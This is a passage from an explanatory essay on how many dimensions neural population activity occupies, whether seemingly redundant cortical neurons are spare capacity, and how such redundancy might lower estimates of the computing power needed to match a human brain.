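The number of reliable components also depends on how many neurons are recorded. A component's variance grows in proportion to the number of recorded neurons that take part in it, while private noise in the same direction stays constant. Recording more neurons therefore raises weaker components above the noise. Suppose shared activity follows a power law with an exponent of 1.2, the value Pospisil and Pillow found for the tail in V1, and 10,000 neurons reveal 100 reliable components. The table shows how many components larger recordings of the same brain would reveal.

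| Neurons recorded | Reliable components | Participation ratio of those components |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 680 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,600 | 16 |

In these recordings, the number of components grows almost sevenfold with each tenfold increase in neurons, while the participation ratio could never exceed 23. An experimenter could accurately report either unbounded or bounded dimensionality, depending on which measure they used.

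Something similar seems to have happened with the real data. In their reply to reviewers, Wang and colleagues point out that when Manley and colleagues analysed their own recordings with principal component analysis, the standard method on which the participation ratio relies, the dimensionality levelled off. Dahmen and colleagues likewise caution that their plateau may not hold for methods that count significant components without weighting them by variance.

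The choice of neurons may account for part of the remaining difference. Wang and colleagues show that D levels off when experimenters add neurons at random from the whole brain, but keeps growing when they start with a cluster of similar neurons and expand outwards. Each expansion brings in neurons that behave differently from those already included. Imaging a growing patch of cortex falls between the two cases, since neighbouring neurons are often similar. In the zebrafish, imaging a growing region gave results closer to those of random sampling.

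A mouse's cortex has a finite number of neurons, and the number of linear dimensions cannot exceed it, so "unbounded" can only mean that no plateau has appeared so far. It is unknown whether the number of reliable components would level off in a complete recording of the cortex. The participation ratio could not be used to settle this, because it can level off whether or not the number of components does.

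### How the recording shapes the estimate

Estimates of dimensionality are biased when an experiment includes few neurons, few stimuli or little time. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio:

1/D_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/N + 1/D_true,

where P is the number of stimuli and N the number of neurons. An experiment with 300 of each would measure about 60 dimensions if the true number were 100, about 130 if it were 1,000 and about 150 if it were infinite. Such an experiment can tell 100 dimensions from 1,000, but it can hardly tell 1,000 from any larger number.

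The bias arises because the usual calculation multiplies some responses by themselves, which makes the eigenvalues look more unequal than they are. Chun and colleagues remove it by averaging only products of responses that involve different stimuli and different neurons. With two repetitions of each stimulus, they can also remove most of the effect of noise. In their tests on brain recordings, the corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as they changed the sample size.

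Small samples can also hide a plateau. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that dimensionality in the sensory cortex of alert rats grew in proportion to the number of neurons, and grew faster between trials than during a stimulus. The formula for D predicts nearly proportional growth whenever N is much smaller than 1/r², so dimensionality could grow this way in a small group of neurons and still plateau in a large one. Strong shared patterns are easier to detect, and *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* reports that recordings of tens of neurons in the monkey visual cortex were enough to identify the main patterns of shared variability.

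The duration of a movement also limits how many dimensions a recording of it can show. Cortical activity typically stays correlated with itself for about 100 milliseconds, so a reach that lasts a second provides only about ten independent samples. The activity during one reach therefore cannot show many more than ten dimensions, even if the neurons are capable of more. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, used this limit to re-examine the low dimensionality of activity in the motor cortex of monkeys, which many researchers have taken as evidence that the brain's wiring is specially organised to produce simple activity.

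Zhao and colleagues calculated the dimensionality of activity in a network with entirely random connections, accounting for the short recording time, and the result matched the monkey data. Recordings this short would give a low number for many kinds of network, so they do not conclude that the motor cortex is wired at random. They suggest stronger tests, such as comparing how the pattern of fluctuations changes between two behaviours, because that change depends more on the wiring.

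Laboratory tasks also limit the estimate. An animal that repeats a few reaches uses only some of the patterns its motor cortex can produce. Perich notes that the motor cortex appears higher-dimensional when experimenters record a broad range of movements, and expects future estimates in general to exceed the early ones.

Amin (2026), in *Structure is in the zoom*, shows how much the growth of dimensionality depends on the way an analyst takes subsets of the data. Researchers often describe this growth by an exponent θ, with D proportional to the size of the subset raised to the power θ, and treat the exponent as a property of the neural code. Amin analysed one recording of 11,311 V1 neurons in a mouse that viewed moving gratings and obtained three different exponents:

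- 0.25 when he added presentations of the gratings at random,
- 0.30 when he added one direction of motion after another,
- 0.35 when he added neighbouring neurons.

If the exponents held over a thousandfold increase in data, the number of dimensions would grow by a factor of 5.6 with the lowest exponent and 11 with the highest.

Sample size alone can account for much of an exponent. With independent samples and a true dimensionality of 100, the measured D rises steeply up to 100 samples and then flattens out. The local exponent is about 0.67 at 50 samples and 0.15 at 550, so an analyst who starts with larger subsets finds slower growth in the same population. Amin therefore compared each exponent with the exponent from random subsets of the same sizes. The two were almost equal for random presentations and for neighbouring neurons. For directions of motion, random subsets gave only 0.065,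 so most of the exponent of 0.30 reflected real differences between responses to different directions.

Amin's result shows that extrapolating from a growth exponent is unjustified without first checking how much of the exponent random subsets would produce. Because the result concerns the rate of growth, it does not by itself establish whether dimensionality has a ceiling.

### Noise, movement and weak dimensions

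Cortical activity can occupy many dimensions without the neurons representing equally many features of the outside world. In eight recordings of V1 during moving gratings, Amin separated the average response to each direction from the trial-to-trial fluctuations around it. The averages occupied 4 to 6 dimensions and the fluctuations 73 to 173, so most of the dimensions came from activity that varied while the stimulus stayed the same.

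Some of that activity varies with the state of the animal's body. In electrode recordings from another laboratory, Amin found that at least one of the three strongest fluctuations tracked running speed in 29 of 32 mice, and at least one tracked pupil size in 25 of the 26 mice with eye measurements. The 16 strongest dimensions in Manley and colleagues' recordings were also related to behaviour. Such signals may help the cortex, for instance by distinguishing an object's motion from the animal's own. But an experimenter counting the visual features that V1 represents would have to exclude these signals.

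Amin found that the pattern of the fluctuations depended on the direction of the grating, even after he removed the average responses that a linear decoder uses. A nonlinear decoder could therefore, in principle, read the direction from the fluctuations alone. About half of the effect arose because each neuron's variability rises with its average response, and the rest came from correlations that changed with direction.

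Dimensions with little variance can still be important, because a pattern's variance depends partly on how often it occurs. If a group of neurons signals a predator and is active 0.1% of the time, its pattern has 1/250 of the variance of an equally strong pattern that is active half the time. The rarer pattern would barely affect the participation ratio, and a short recording might miss it altogether.

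A weak pattern can also be easy to read if there is little noise along the same direction. In mouse V1, for example, directions with little noise held much of the information about gratings. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, researchers aligned different people's responses to the same scenes and found that the dimensions largely matched between brains, including many with low variance. Random noise would not match between brains, so these dimensions must carry something about the scenes.

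Researchers cannot check components of spontaneous activity by comparing two mice, because mice that are shown no stimulus have no common sequence of events. A component that appears in both halves of a population is reliable in the sense that many neurons share it. They might share it because they take part in the same computation, because a common input drives them, or because the brain moved slightly under the microscope. Even a genuine pattern has no effect on behaviour unless other neurons respond to it, and a neuron that amplifies a weak pattern also amplifies any noise that arrives with it.

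Recording more neurons would reveal more of these components but could not show which of them the brain uses. Experimenters could test whether the brain uses a weak component by stimulating the right neurons together to reproduce it, then measuring whether other areas or the animal's behaviour changed. The experiments that stimulated small groups of neurons show that stimulation can influence perception. Reproducing a weak component that spans the cortex would be harder, because it would require small, precisely balanced changes in thousands of cells at once.

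## Whether redundant neurons are spare computing capacity

By several estimates, a small share of the neurons in mouse V1 carries nearly all the information that the area holds about the direction of moving stripes. This invites the conclusion that the other neurons are spare, and that an artificial system could do V1's work with far fewer units. The argument runs as follows:

1. A small fraction of the neurons carries nearly all the information about a stimulus.
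2. The other neurons therefore add little to what the area represents.
3. A system without them could therefore compute just as much.

The recordings are directly relevant only to the first statement, and only for a few stimuli. The second statement is about everything the area represents, and the third is about computing capacity, which is different from information. Kafashan and colleagues, whose N95 estimate supports the first statement, claim only that smaller groups of neurons would be enough to recover most of the sensory information.

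### Which neurons an area could lose

The small fraction could be a special set of highly informative neurons, or it could be any random sample of the right size. Kafashan and colleagues looked for a special set among the roughly 330 neurons in a recording. They built a group by repeatedly adding the neuron that increased the information most. About 30% of the neurons held 90% of the recording's information for telling stripes drifting at 0 degrees from stripes drifting at 45 degrees, but the same neurons held only about 55% of the information for telling 45 degrees from 90 degrees.

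Under the scaling law in the theory section, a random 30% of the neurons would hold about 39% of the recorded information if N95 is 13,000. The chosen neurons therefore kept a small part of their advantage when the directions changed.

The researchers then ranked neurons by their average contribution across all pairs of neighbouring directions. Reaching 90% of the information took about as many neurons in this order as in a random order. When they shuffled trials to remove the noise correlations, the ranked order did require fewer neurons. A likely reason is that without shared noise each neuron adds a fixed amount, so starting with the best ones helps. With shared noise, a neuron's contribution depends on which others are already in the group, and a poorly tuned neuron can help by cancelling noise.

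No particular neuron in V1 therefore seems to be spare. Each is unnecessary for judging direction only when enough others remain, so the argument for spare capacity has to be about removing neurons at random. Two caveats support that argument: light from the surrounding tissue may have made some uninformative neurons look informative, and earlier studies found small, highly informative groups of neurons in the auditory and prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

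### From one variable to everything an area represents

Random removal makes the second statement more plausible. If every neuron responds in its own way to many variables, a random sample that carries 95% of the information about one variable may also carry 95% of the information about the others.

The sample must still be large enough to separate the variables. When several variables change at once, a linear decoder for one of them has to ignore the directions in which the others move the population's activity. If the effects of K variables point in random directions, this removes about K/N of the information that N neurons would hold about each variable without a ceiling. A sample of 13,000 neurons that carries 95% of the ceiling for one variable would still carry 94.6% for each of 1,000 variables and 81% for each of 10,000, but it could not separate more than 13,000. A population of 500,000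 neurons would carry more than 99% for each of up to 13,000 variables.

A smaller population loses a much larger share of the information about weakly represented variables. Suppose that each neuron responds to some feature a tenth as strongly as it does to direction, and that the ceiling on information is the same for both. Each neuron then contributes a hundredth as much information, so the half-saturation size is 100 times as large. The sample of 13,000 neurons would carry 16% of the ceiling for this feature, compared with 88% for a V1 of 500,000 neurons. An experimenter who tested only direction would miss this loss. The difference would be smaller if the feature also had a lower ceiling.

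Natural scenes are a harder test than gratings because they contain many features. Kafashan and colleagues do not expect natural scenes to require fewer neurons than gratings. A single natural image activates a smaller share of V1 than a grating does, but different images activate different neurons. A group of neurons that separates one pair of images well may be useless for another pair, so representing a wide range of images takes more neurons overall.

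A neuron that adds nothing in one task may matter in another. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) note that one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and flexible behaviour. If those neurons served only that task, the area would run out of neurons after two or three tasks, so they conclude that the neurons take part in many. Most laboratory animals learn only a few tasks, so experiments may miss what a seemingly redundant neuron contributes.

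### Neurons that add functions without adding information

Even if a sample of neurons kept all the information about every variable, the third statement would not follow, because a neuron can make a new function available without adding information. The neuron tuned to vertical red lines in the first section is an example.

The simplest example uses two input neurons that are each either active (1) or silent (0). A downstream reader should fire when exactly one of them is active, a function called exclusive-or. The reader adds up its inputs with weights w₁ and w₂ and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ. To respond correctly to a single active input, it needs w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. To stay silent when both inputs are silent, it needs θ ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, so the reader fires when both inputs are active, and no choice of weights can compute exclusive-or.

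Now add a third neuron that fires only when both inputs are active. The reader can compute

input 1 + input 2 − 2 × (third neuron)

and fire when the total exceeds 0.5. The total is 0 when both inputs are silent, 1 when one is active and 0 when both are active.

The third neuron adds no information, because the other two completely determine its activity. If the four input patterns are equally likely, the three neurons separately carry 1, 1 and 0.81 bits about the pattern, while the group carries 2 bits, so the redundancy is 0.81 bits. An experimenter who removed redundant neurons could discard the third one, but the reader would then no longer be able to compute exclusive-or.

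The extra neuron has to be nonlinear. A neuron that only adds the two inputs gives a linear readout nothing new, because the readout can already compute that sum with its own weights. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* describes exclusive-or as a neural code. If active neurons count as +1 and silent ones as −1, the answer is minus the product of the two responses. If the extra neuron computes that product, a linear readout can get the answer from it.

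### How many patterns a linear reader can separate

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how the number of functions grows with the number of dimensions. His theorem gives the number of ways a linear reader can divide a set of patterns into two groups, such as "respond" and "stay silent". A set of p patterns has 2ᵖ possible groupings. Let C(p, N) be the number of these groupings that a linear reader can make when the patterns are points in N dimensions with no special alignment.

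Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the answer by adding one pattern at a time. In some of the groupings already counted, the boundary between the two groups can pass exactly through the new point. A slight shift then puts the point on either side, so one grouping becomes two. All the other groupings force the point onto one side. Making a boundary pass through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so there are C(p, N − 1) groupings of the kind that split. This gives

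C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1),

which leads to

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

An adjustable threshold counts as one extra dimension, so two input neurons and a threshold give three dimensions. With three dimensions, a reader can make 14 of the 16 groupings of four patterns, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. The third neuron adds a fourth dimension, which makes all 16 possible.

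A linear reader with N dimensions can make every grouping of up to N patterns and exactly half of the groupings of 2N patterns. In large populations, the fraction it can make falls abruptly as patterns are added. With 100 dimensions, the fraction is more than 99.9% for 150 patterns, 50% for 200 and less than 0.1% for 250. People usually summarize this by saying that a linear reader can learn about two random patterns per dimension.

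In the theorem, neurons matter only if they add dimensions, and a thousand neurons with identical tuning supply only one. But the theorem ignores noise, and redundant neurons can make a noisy dimension usable without adding a new one. Suppose two patterns differ along some dimension by one spike in a neuron whose noise has a standard deviation of 4 spikes. A decoder reading that neuron can identify which pattern occurred only 55% of the time. With 100 such neurons and independent noise, it is right 89% of the time.

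### A compact code that is hard to read

A code can keep nearly all the information about a variable in very few neurons and still be a poor basis for computation. *Random Compressed Coding with Neurons* (Blanco Malerba, Pieropan and colleagues, 2022) models a large layer of neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves that sends random connections to a much smaller layer, whose neurons have irregular tuning curves with many peaks. The error in the small layer can fall exponentially with the number of neurons, whereas with ordinary bell-shaped tuning and independent noise it typically falls as the inverse square root of that number.

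For example, each neuron might have an independent random average response to each of 500 stimulus values, with a noise variance half the variance of those averages. By a standard bound, the average chance that the best decoder picks the wrong value from N neurons is then at most 250 × 2^(−N/2), so thirty neurons are enough to bring it below 1%.

By this standard, a large population with bell-shaped tuning to one variable looks wasteful. But the compact code's tuning curves are irregular, so two very different stimuli can produce similar activity, and a little noise can make the decoder confuse them, which Blanco Malerba and colleagues call a catastrophic error. Smoother tuning makes these errors rarer but makes small errors larger, and the best code balances the two. The group's analysis of recordings from monkey motor cortex suggested that neurons there use a code of this kind.

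A linear reader can also compute few functions from the 30 neurons. With a threshold, they provide 31 dimensions, enough for the reader to learn to classify about 62 random patterns. It would fail on almost every arbitrary division of the 500 values into two groups, although the neurons identify the value more than 99% of the time. Learning such divisions would take about 250 dimensions, so another layer would have to expand the code again. An animal does not need all these groupings if it needs only smooth functions of the variable, such as whether a line leans left or right.

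### Evidence that cortical neurons mix variables

These examples matter for the cortex only if its neurons combine variables nonlinearly. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. The 12 possible sequences and two types of memory test gave 24 conditions. Many neurons responded to particular combinations of object, position in the sequence and type of test. The researchers could still decode each of these from the population after removing each neuron's average preference for it.

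They also estimated dimensionality from the number of ways a linear reader could group the conditions. Dimensionality was close to its maximum of 24 on correct trials and fell sharply on error trials. The identity of the objects could still be decoded on error trials, so that information was still present, but in a form that supported fewer functions. This evidence is correlational, so a lapse of attention could have caused both the error and the change in activity.

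It is unclear how common neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in these two areas of the monkey cortex, with more in the prefrontal area. A population of neurons that only add up variables cannot supply more dimensions than there are variables, whatever its size, so any further dimensions must come from nonlinear neurons.

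The prefrontal result is also weak evidence that the cortex needs all its neurons. Separating 24 conditions takes only 24 dimensions, which a few dozen reliable units could provide. The result does show that different neurons should respond to different combinations. An animal's whole repertoire may involve far more conditions, but no experiment has tested close to that many.

### Why more dimensions are not always better

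A code that lets a linear decoder group conditions in every possible way can be bad at applying a rule to new cases. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, illustrate this with four conditions: two contexts, each with a rewarded and an unrewarded case. Suppose the average responses to the four conditions lie at the corners of a square, with context varying along one side and reward along the other. A decoder trained to distinguish the contexts using only the rewarded cases will also work on the unrewarded ones, because the contexts differ in the same direction in both. But the square lies in a plane, so no linear decoder can compute exclusive-or from it, which would require separating one diagonal pair of corners from the other.

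If the four responses instead lie at random places in a space with many dimensions, a linear reader can make every grouping, but a decoder trained on the rewarded cases will do no better than chance on the unrewarded ones. A bent square is a compromise in which one corner lies far enough out of the plane to make exclusive-or possible, while the sides remain nearly parallel, so the decoder still generalises.

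Bernardi and colleagues tested for this compromise in 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The correct responses and rewards changed together without warning every 50 to 70 trials. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, the monkeys performed above chance on the others, so they had learned that the rules changed as a set.

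Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two groups of four. In the first second after an image appeared, a linear decoder could make nearly all of these divisions, with an average accuracy of 88% to 89% in the three areas. A code with the geometry of an undistorted box would have allowed significantly worse decoding. Decoders for reward and for the correct action also generalised to conditions they had not been trained on. The neurons therefore supported many functions as well as generalisation.

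Generalisation for context was 7 to 11 percentage points worse on error trials. Ordinary decoding of context fell by a similar 5 to 7 points, but that drop could have been due to chance. The comparison therefore does not show that the geometry matters more to the monkeys than the amount of information does.

The cortex may use many dimensions at one stage and few at the next. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys compared two numbers. Prefrontal neurons first represented the numbers and details such as their order. They then represented the decision, "same" or "different", in a few dimensions that also worked for new pairs of numbers. Discarding the details lets the second stage generalise, so its few dimensions are not a sign of wasted capacity.

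### Expansion in the cerebellum

The clearest case of neurons whose function seems to be adding dimensions is in the cerebellum, which lies outside the cortex and helps to coordinate movement. Its granule cells, which are small neurons, make up more than half of all the neurons in the human brain, according to *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding*. Each typically has four inputs from fibres that enter the cerebellum. The granule cells cannot hold more information than these fibres deliver, so most of them would look superfluous if we measured only information.

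Litwin-Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, calculated that the dimensionality of such a layer is highest when each granule cell has about four inputs. A cell with one input only copies it, so it creates no new combinations. Cells with too many inputs become alike because their inputs overlap. If two cells each sample four of 180 fibres at random, they will usually share none, but if each samples 90, they will share 45 on average.

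Later models support the benefit for learning. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* simulated a ball of tissue 80 micrometres across, with about 180 input terminals and 480 granule cells. The granule layer sped up learning when each cell had few inputs, but not when each had many. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* found that a small number of inputs was best for every task it considered, but the best share of active cells depended on the task.

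Expansion has diminishing returns too. If correlations between cells are typically about 0.05, the formula in the previous section gives a participation ratio of 286 for 1,000 cells and 385 for 10,000, and the ratio can't exceed 400 however many cells are added. More cells would still add weak dimensions, but noise would make many of them hard to use.

Litwin-Kumar and colleagues also found that dense wiring becomes better when the connections into the expanded layer can learn from feedback. A network that can learn which combinations it needs does not have to create a large random assortment in advance. Most artificial networks train all their layers this way, so they may need much less expansion than the cerebellum.

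### What else the extra neurons do

Some neurons that add neither information nor functions still solve problems that arise from how brains are built, most obviously private noise. The example neuron from the first section estimates the angle of a line with an error of 10 degrees, and 100 such neurons with independent noise reduce the error to 1 degree. Over a range of 180 degrees, their combined estimate carries about 5.4 bits. A digital system could store it as a single six-bit number, so it would not need the other 99 neurons.

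Neurons are also slow. A neuron that fires 20 spikes per second produces an average of 0.2 spikes in 10 milliseconds, too few for a quick decision, while a hundred such neurons together produce an average of 20. Digital circuits switch millions of times faster, so they do not need parallel copies to give a fast reading, although they still have to finish the computation in time.

Copies also make it possible to correct errors. If one signal is wrong 5% of the time, the majority of three independent copies is wrong only 0.7% of the time. Digital systems also need error correction, but they need little redundancy for it. Computer memory with error correction typically adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. A digital system can also replace a failed part and reload its contents, whereas a brain has to keep working as cells die.

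Extra neurons also make a population easier to read with imprecise connections. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* explains that a decoder with poor weights can be nearly optimal if the noise it fails to remove is smaller than the noise that no decoder can remove. In the theory section's example, where the half-saturation size was 400 neurons, random errors as large as the weights themselves make a decoder of 400 neurons lose 33% of the information it could have extracted, but a decoder of 7,600 loses only 5%. A digital system can store its weights exactly, but it still has to learn them from a limited number of examples, so it may get some of the same benefit from redundancy.

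Neurons are also worth keeping because their synapses store what the brain has learned. By Cover's theorem, a neuron that adds a dimension lets each downstream neuron learn roughly two more patterns, because each downstream neuron has its own adjustable connection to it. If it contacts 1,000 downstream neurons, it adds room for roughly 2,000 learned associations. An exact copy of a neuron adds no dimension, so it can only make the stored weights more precise. If each synapse were either on or off, for example, 100 copies would provide 101 possible strengths, which a digital weight could match with seven bits. An artificial system would therefore still need to store what the brain has learned, but it would not need a separate part for every synapse.

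### Overhead and narrow tasks

The conclusion of the three-step argument does not follow from its premises, but it could still be true for other reasons. A reliable digital system would not need neurons that average out private noise, compensate for slow spiking, protect against cell death or make coarse synapses more precise. It may also be able to do without part of the expansion. Nobody has shown that a small trained layer could do the work of the granule cells, but if one could, an artificial system might omit about half of the human brain's neurons, or more.

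Digital systems can also take mathematical shortcuts. With 1,000 inputs there are about a million products of two inputs, and a brain might need a neuron for each product that downstream neurons use. To compare a set of inputs with a stored pattern across all these products, a computer only has to calculate their dot product, which takes 1,000 multiplications, and square it. The shortcut requires more computation when there are many stored patterns to compare, so it is not always more efficient than calculating the products individually.

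The opposing view is that cortical neurons look redundant because experiments test them in such a narrow range of conditions. The small estimates of N95 come from experiments on one variable that strongly drives many neurons. In monkeys, the redundancy of V4 neurons rose as the animals practised a single task and was usually higher during the task than during passive viewing. Estimates of dimensionality tend to increase when animals do more varied things. These findings would be expected if neurons that look like duplicates in one experiment have different functions in other conditions. But they are also compatible with a great deal of real duplication, because a population can gain dimensions in more varied conditions and still have far fewer dimensions than neurons.

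Both views can be right about the same population. If 100,000 neurons provide 1,000 usable dimensions, with 100 neurons averaging out the noise in each, an artificial system could provide the same dimensions with 1,000 reliable units. The neuron count would then overstate the number of units needed by a factor of 100. An experimenter who decoded a variable that depends on one dimension would find that 100 neurons were enough, and might conclude that the other 99.9% were spare, but removing them would destroy the other 999 dimensions. Nobody has measured how many usable dimensions a cortical area provides across everything an animal does, so the factor for real cortex is unknown.

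## What redundancy implies for the computing power needed to match a brain

Researchers use counts of neurons and synapses to estimate how powerful a computer must be to do everything a brain does. If 100 noisy neurons do the work of one reliable unit, an estimate that includes all 100 may be too high. None of the experiments described so far measured how many neurons one reliable unit could replace, so lowering the estimate to account for redundancy requires assumptions about what the extra neurons do.

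### How brain-based estimates are built

The usual method multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive at each one and by the number of arithmetic operations needed to reproduce each spike's effect. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) used the following values after consulting more than 30 experts.

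| Quantity | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the human brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total operations per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

One operation per spike at each synapse is enough if the spike simply adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. A higher estimate allows for voltage changes that unfold over about 20 milliseconds and for other complications. The computer must also work out when each neuron fires, which adds another 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, depending on how detailed its neuron model is. Carlsmith guessed that learning would fit within the same range.

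Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match a brain, given the right software, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. These figures are estimates of sufficient computing power, which may be far more than the minimum. He compared the method to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many are enough to build one like it, though a better design might use fewer.

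Carlsmith does not lower his estimate to account for redundancy. He lists redundancy among the reasons his range could be too high, because many models in neuroscience treat a group of neurons as copies of one variable, and digital computers lack the noise that such a group averages out. He writes that the true requirement might be "possibly much smaller", but he gives no number and says he would investigate this topic first if he had more time. Several experts also suggested to him that noise in the brain limits how much computation it can be doing, but he did not try to work out that limit.

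He also gives probabilities for different amounts of computing power, including 30% for 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second and another 30% for 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. They apply to a model with one unit per neuron and one connection per synapse, so they exclude any saving from merging redundant neurons.

Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, suggested that one neuron is probably too unreliable to represent a variable alone, which would explain why the brain uses so many for each one (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*, 2019). He expected artificial systems to use methods better suited to silicon and therefore to need less computation than an estimate scaled up from the retina would suggest. This was an expert's judgement, and he did not say how much less they would need.

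Another method takes a part of the nervous system that artificial systems can imitate, usually the retina, and scales up the computation it requires to the whole brain. In principle this avoids counting redundant neurons, because engineers can reproduce what the tissue does without reproducing every cell. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations per second, while two more recent neural-network models imply 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. As Carlsmith describes them, however, all three published estimates multiply the computation per ganglion cell by about a million cells, so they include the overlap between those cells, which Puchalla and colleagues put at about tenfold in the salamander.

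### Where a discount would enter

Suppose a brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, every neuron fires once a second on average, and each spike at a synapse takes ten operations to reproduce. The total is then 10¹⁵ operations per second. If one reliable unit replaces each group of 100 neurons, 10⁹ units remain, and the total seems to fall to 10¹³. But the lower figure assumes that each unit has 1,000 connections and sends one signal per second, and either number could be higher.

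A group of 100 neurons that each fire once a second produces a spike every 10 milliseconds on average, so the group can signal a sudden change quickly. A single unit that replaced the group would respond too slowly if it updated its output once a second. If it updated 100 times a second, it would use each connection 100 times as often as a neuron did, which would cancel the saving from using fewer units. Some of the saving would remain if the signal changed slowly or the unit sent an update only when something changed.

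The number of connections is just as uncertain. If the 1,000 synapses on each neuron come from only ten groups of 100 neurons, and every neuron in the receiving group gets input from the same ten groups, the merged unit needs ten connections. The total number of connections then falls by a factor of 10,000. At the other extreme, the 100 neurons might get the same signal from entirely different inputs. The merged unit would then need 100,000 connections to keep them all, and the total would not fall, although many of those inputs might also be unnecessary.

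The saving is more straightforward for the calculations that determine when neurons fire, because a simulation runs them at regular intervals whether or not the neurons fire. One widely used model takes 13 operations to simulate one neuron for a millisecond. It would need 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 10¹¹ neurons and 1.3 × 10¹³ for 10⁹ units.

### Three illustrative discounts

The table applies three assumptions to the same starting figure of 10¹⁵. The results illustrate how the assumptions work and are not estimates for the human brain.

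| Discount | Assumption | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | A computer must process every neuron's spikes | 10¹⁵ |
| Averaging private noise | One unit with 1,000 connections replaces 100 neurons and updates between 1 and 100 times a second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |
| N95 divided by the neurons in an area | 48,000 of the 283,000 to 655,500 neurons in mouse V1 are enough, and the same share applies to the whole brain | 7 × 10¹³ to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |

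Applying no discount for redundancy is right if neurons that look alike in one experiment do different work in others. It could also be roughly right for a brain with many neurons that are true copies of each other, if the units that replaced them had to update so often that they needed about as much computing power as the neurons would have.

One reliable unit can replace 100 noisy neurons only if those neurons respond identically to everything and differ only in their private noise. If their tuning differs, merging them removes dimensions that other neurons may use. The group size of 100 is invented for this example, and the real size cannot be calculated from noise correlations. With a noise correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 neurons is only as accurate as averaging 9.2 independent ones, but one reliable unit would still replace all 100. To measure the group size, an experimenter would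 have to find out how many neurons remain interchangeable across everything an animal does.

Dividing N95 by the number of neurons in an area does not give a valid discount for a whole brain. N95 measures how many neurons carry most of the information about a single variable, and neurons that add nothing to that information can still be needed for computation, as the previous section explained. The result also depends on the recording used. Using 13,000 neurons, the N95 for faint stripes, lowers it to between 2 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹³. Using the estimate of about a million neurons, from the largest recordings, leaves no discount.

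N95 is also a count of neurons, so the share of an area's neurons it represents depends on the area's size. Human V1 has more than 100 million neurons. If 48,000 were enough there too, the share would be under 0.05% and the whole-brain figure would fall below 5 × 10¹¹, only because human V1 is larger. A random sample of neurons would also not keep working as before if the rest were removed. If 17% of neurons remained, each would lose 83% of its inputs, and only about 3% of synapses would still connect two surviving neurons.

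Counting parts can also overstate computing power when none of the parts are redundant. Carlsmith gives the example of Nvidia's V100, a graphics chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that switch up to 10⁹ times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per cycle would give 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The chip performs about 10¹⁴, because each operation takes many transistors. Removing most of the transistors would break the chip, even though the count overstates its computing power by a factor of 200,000. Similarly, many neurons could each be necessary for an operation that a computer performs in one step.

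The cerebellum's share of an estimate depends heavily on what is being counted. It has about 80% of the brain's neurons but about 10% of its mass, and uses less than 10% of its energy. Some people born without a cerebellum are reported to have only mild intellectual impairments, though others are severely affected. Carlsmith still includes it in his estimate because he aims to match everything a brain can do, including finely controlled movement. He doubts that leaving out dispensable tissue would change the total by as much as a factor of ten.

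### Redundancy and the room for better software

How far software could improve is another guide to how much a brain-based estimate could shrink. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that better software could make a given amount of computing about 10¹³ times as effective (13 orders of magnitude).

Their estimate is about the computation needed to train an AI system. They assume that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, or 10¹⁵ per second for about 30 years. They projected that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹. If each operation were equally useful in both, the human brain would learn 10⁵ times as efficiently, which suggests that AI training could become more efficient by at least five orders of magnitude. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for systems that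 learn more efficiently than people do. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

A system could be more efficient than a person by studying for much more of its time, learning from better material, and using better algorithms. Its algorithms might be better because brains have to satisfy biological constraints, people have to coordinate through language, and evolution is a blind search. Redundancy could be one of those biological constraints, but Davidson and colleagues do not quantify it separately, so their figure of 13 is not evidence that most neurons are redundant.

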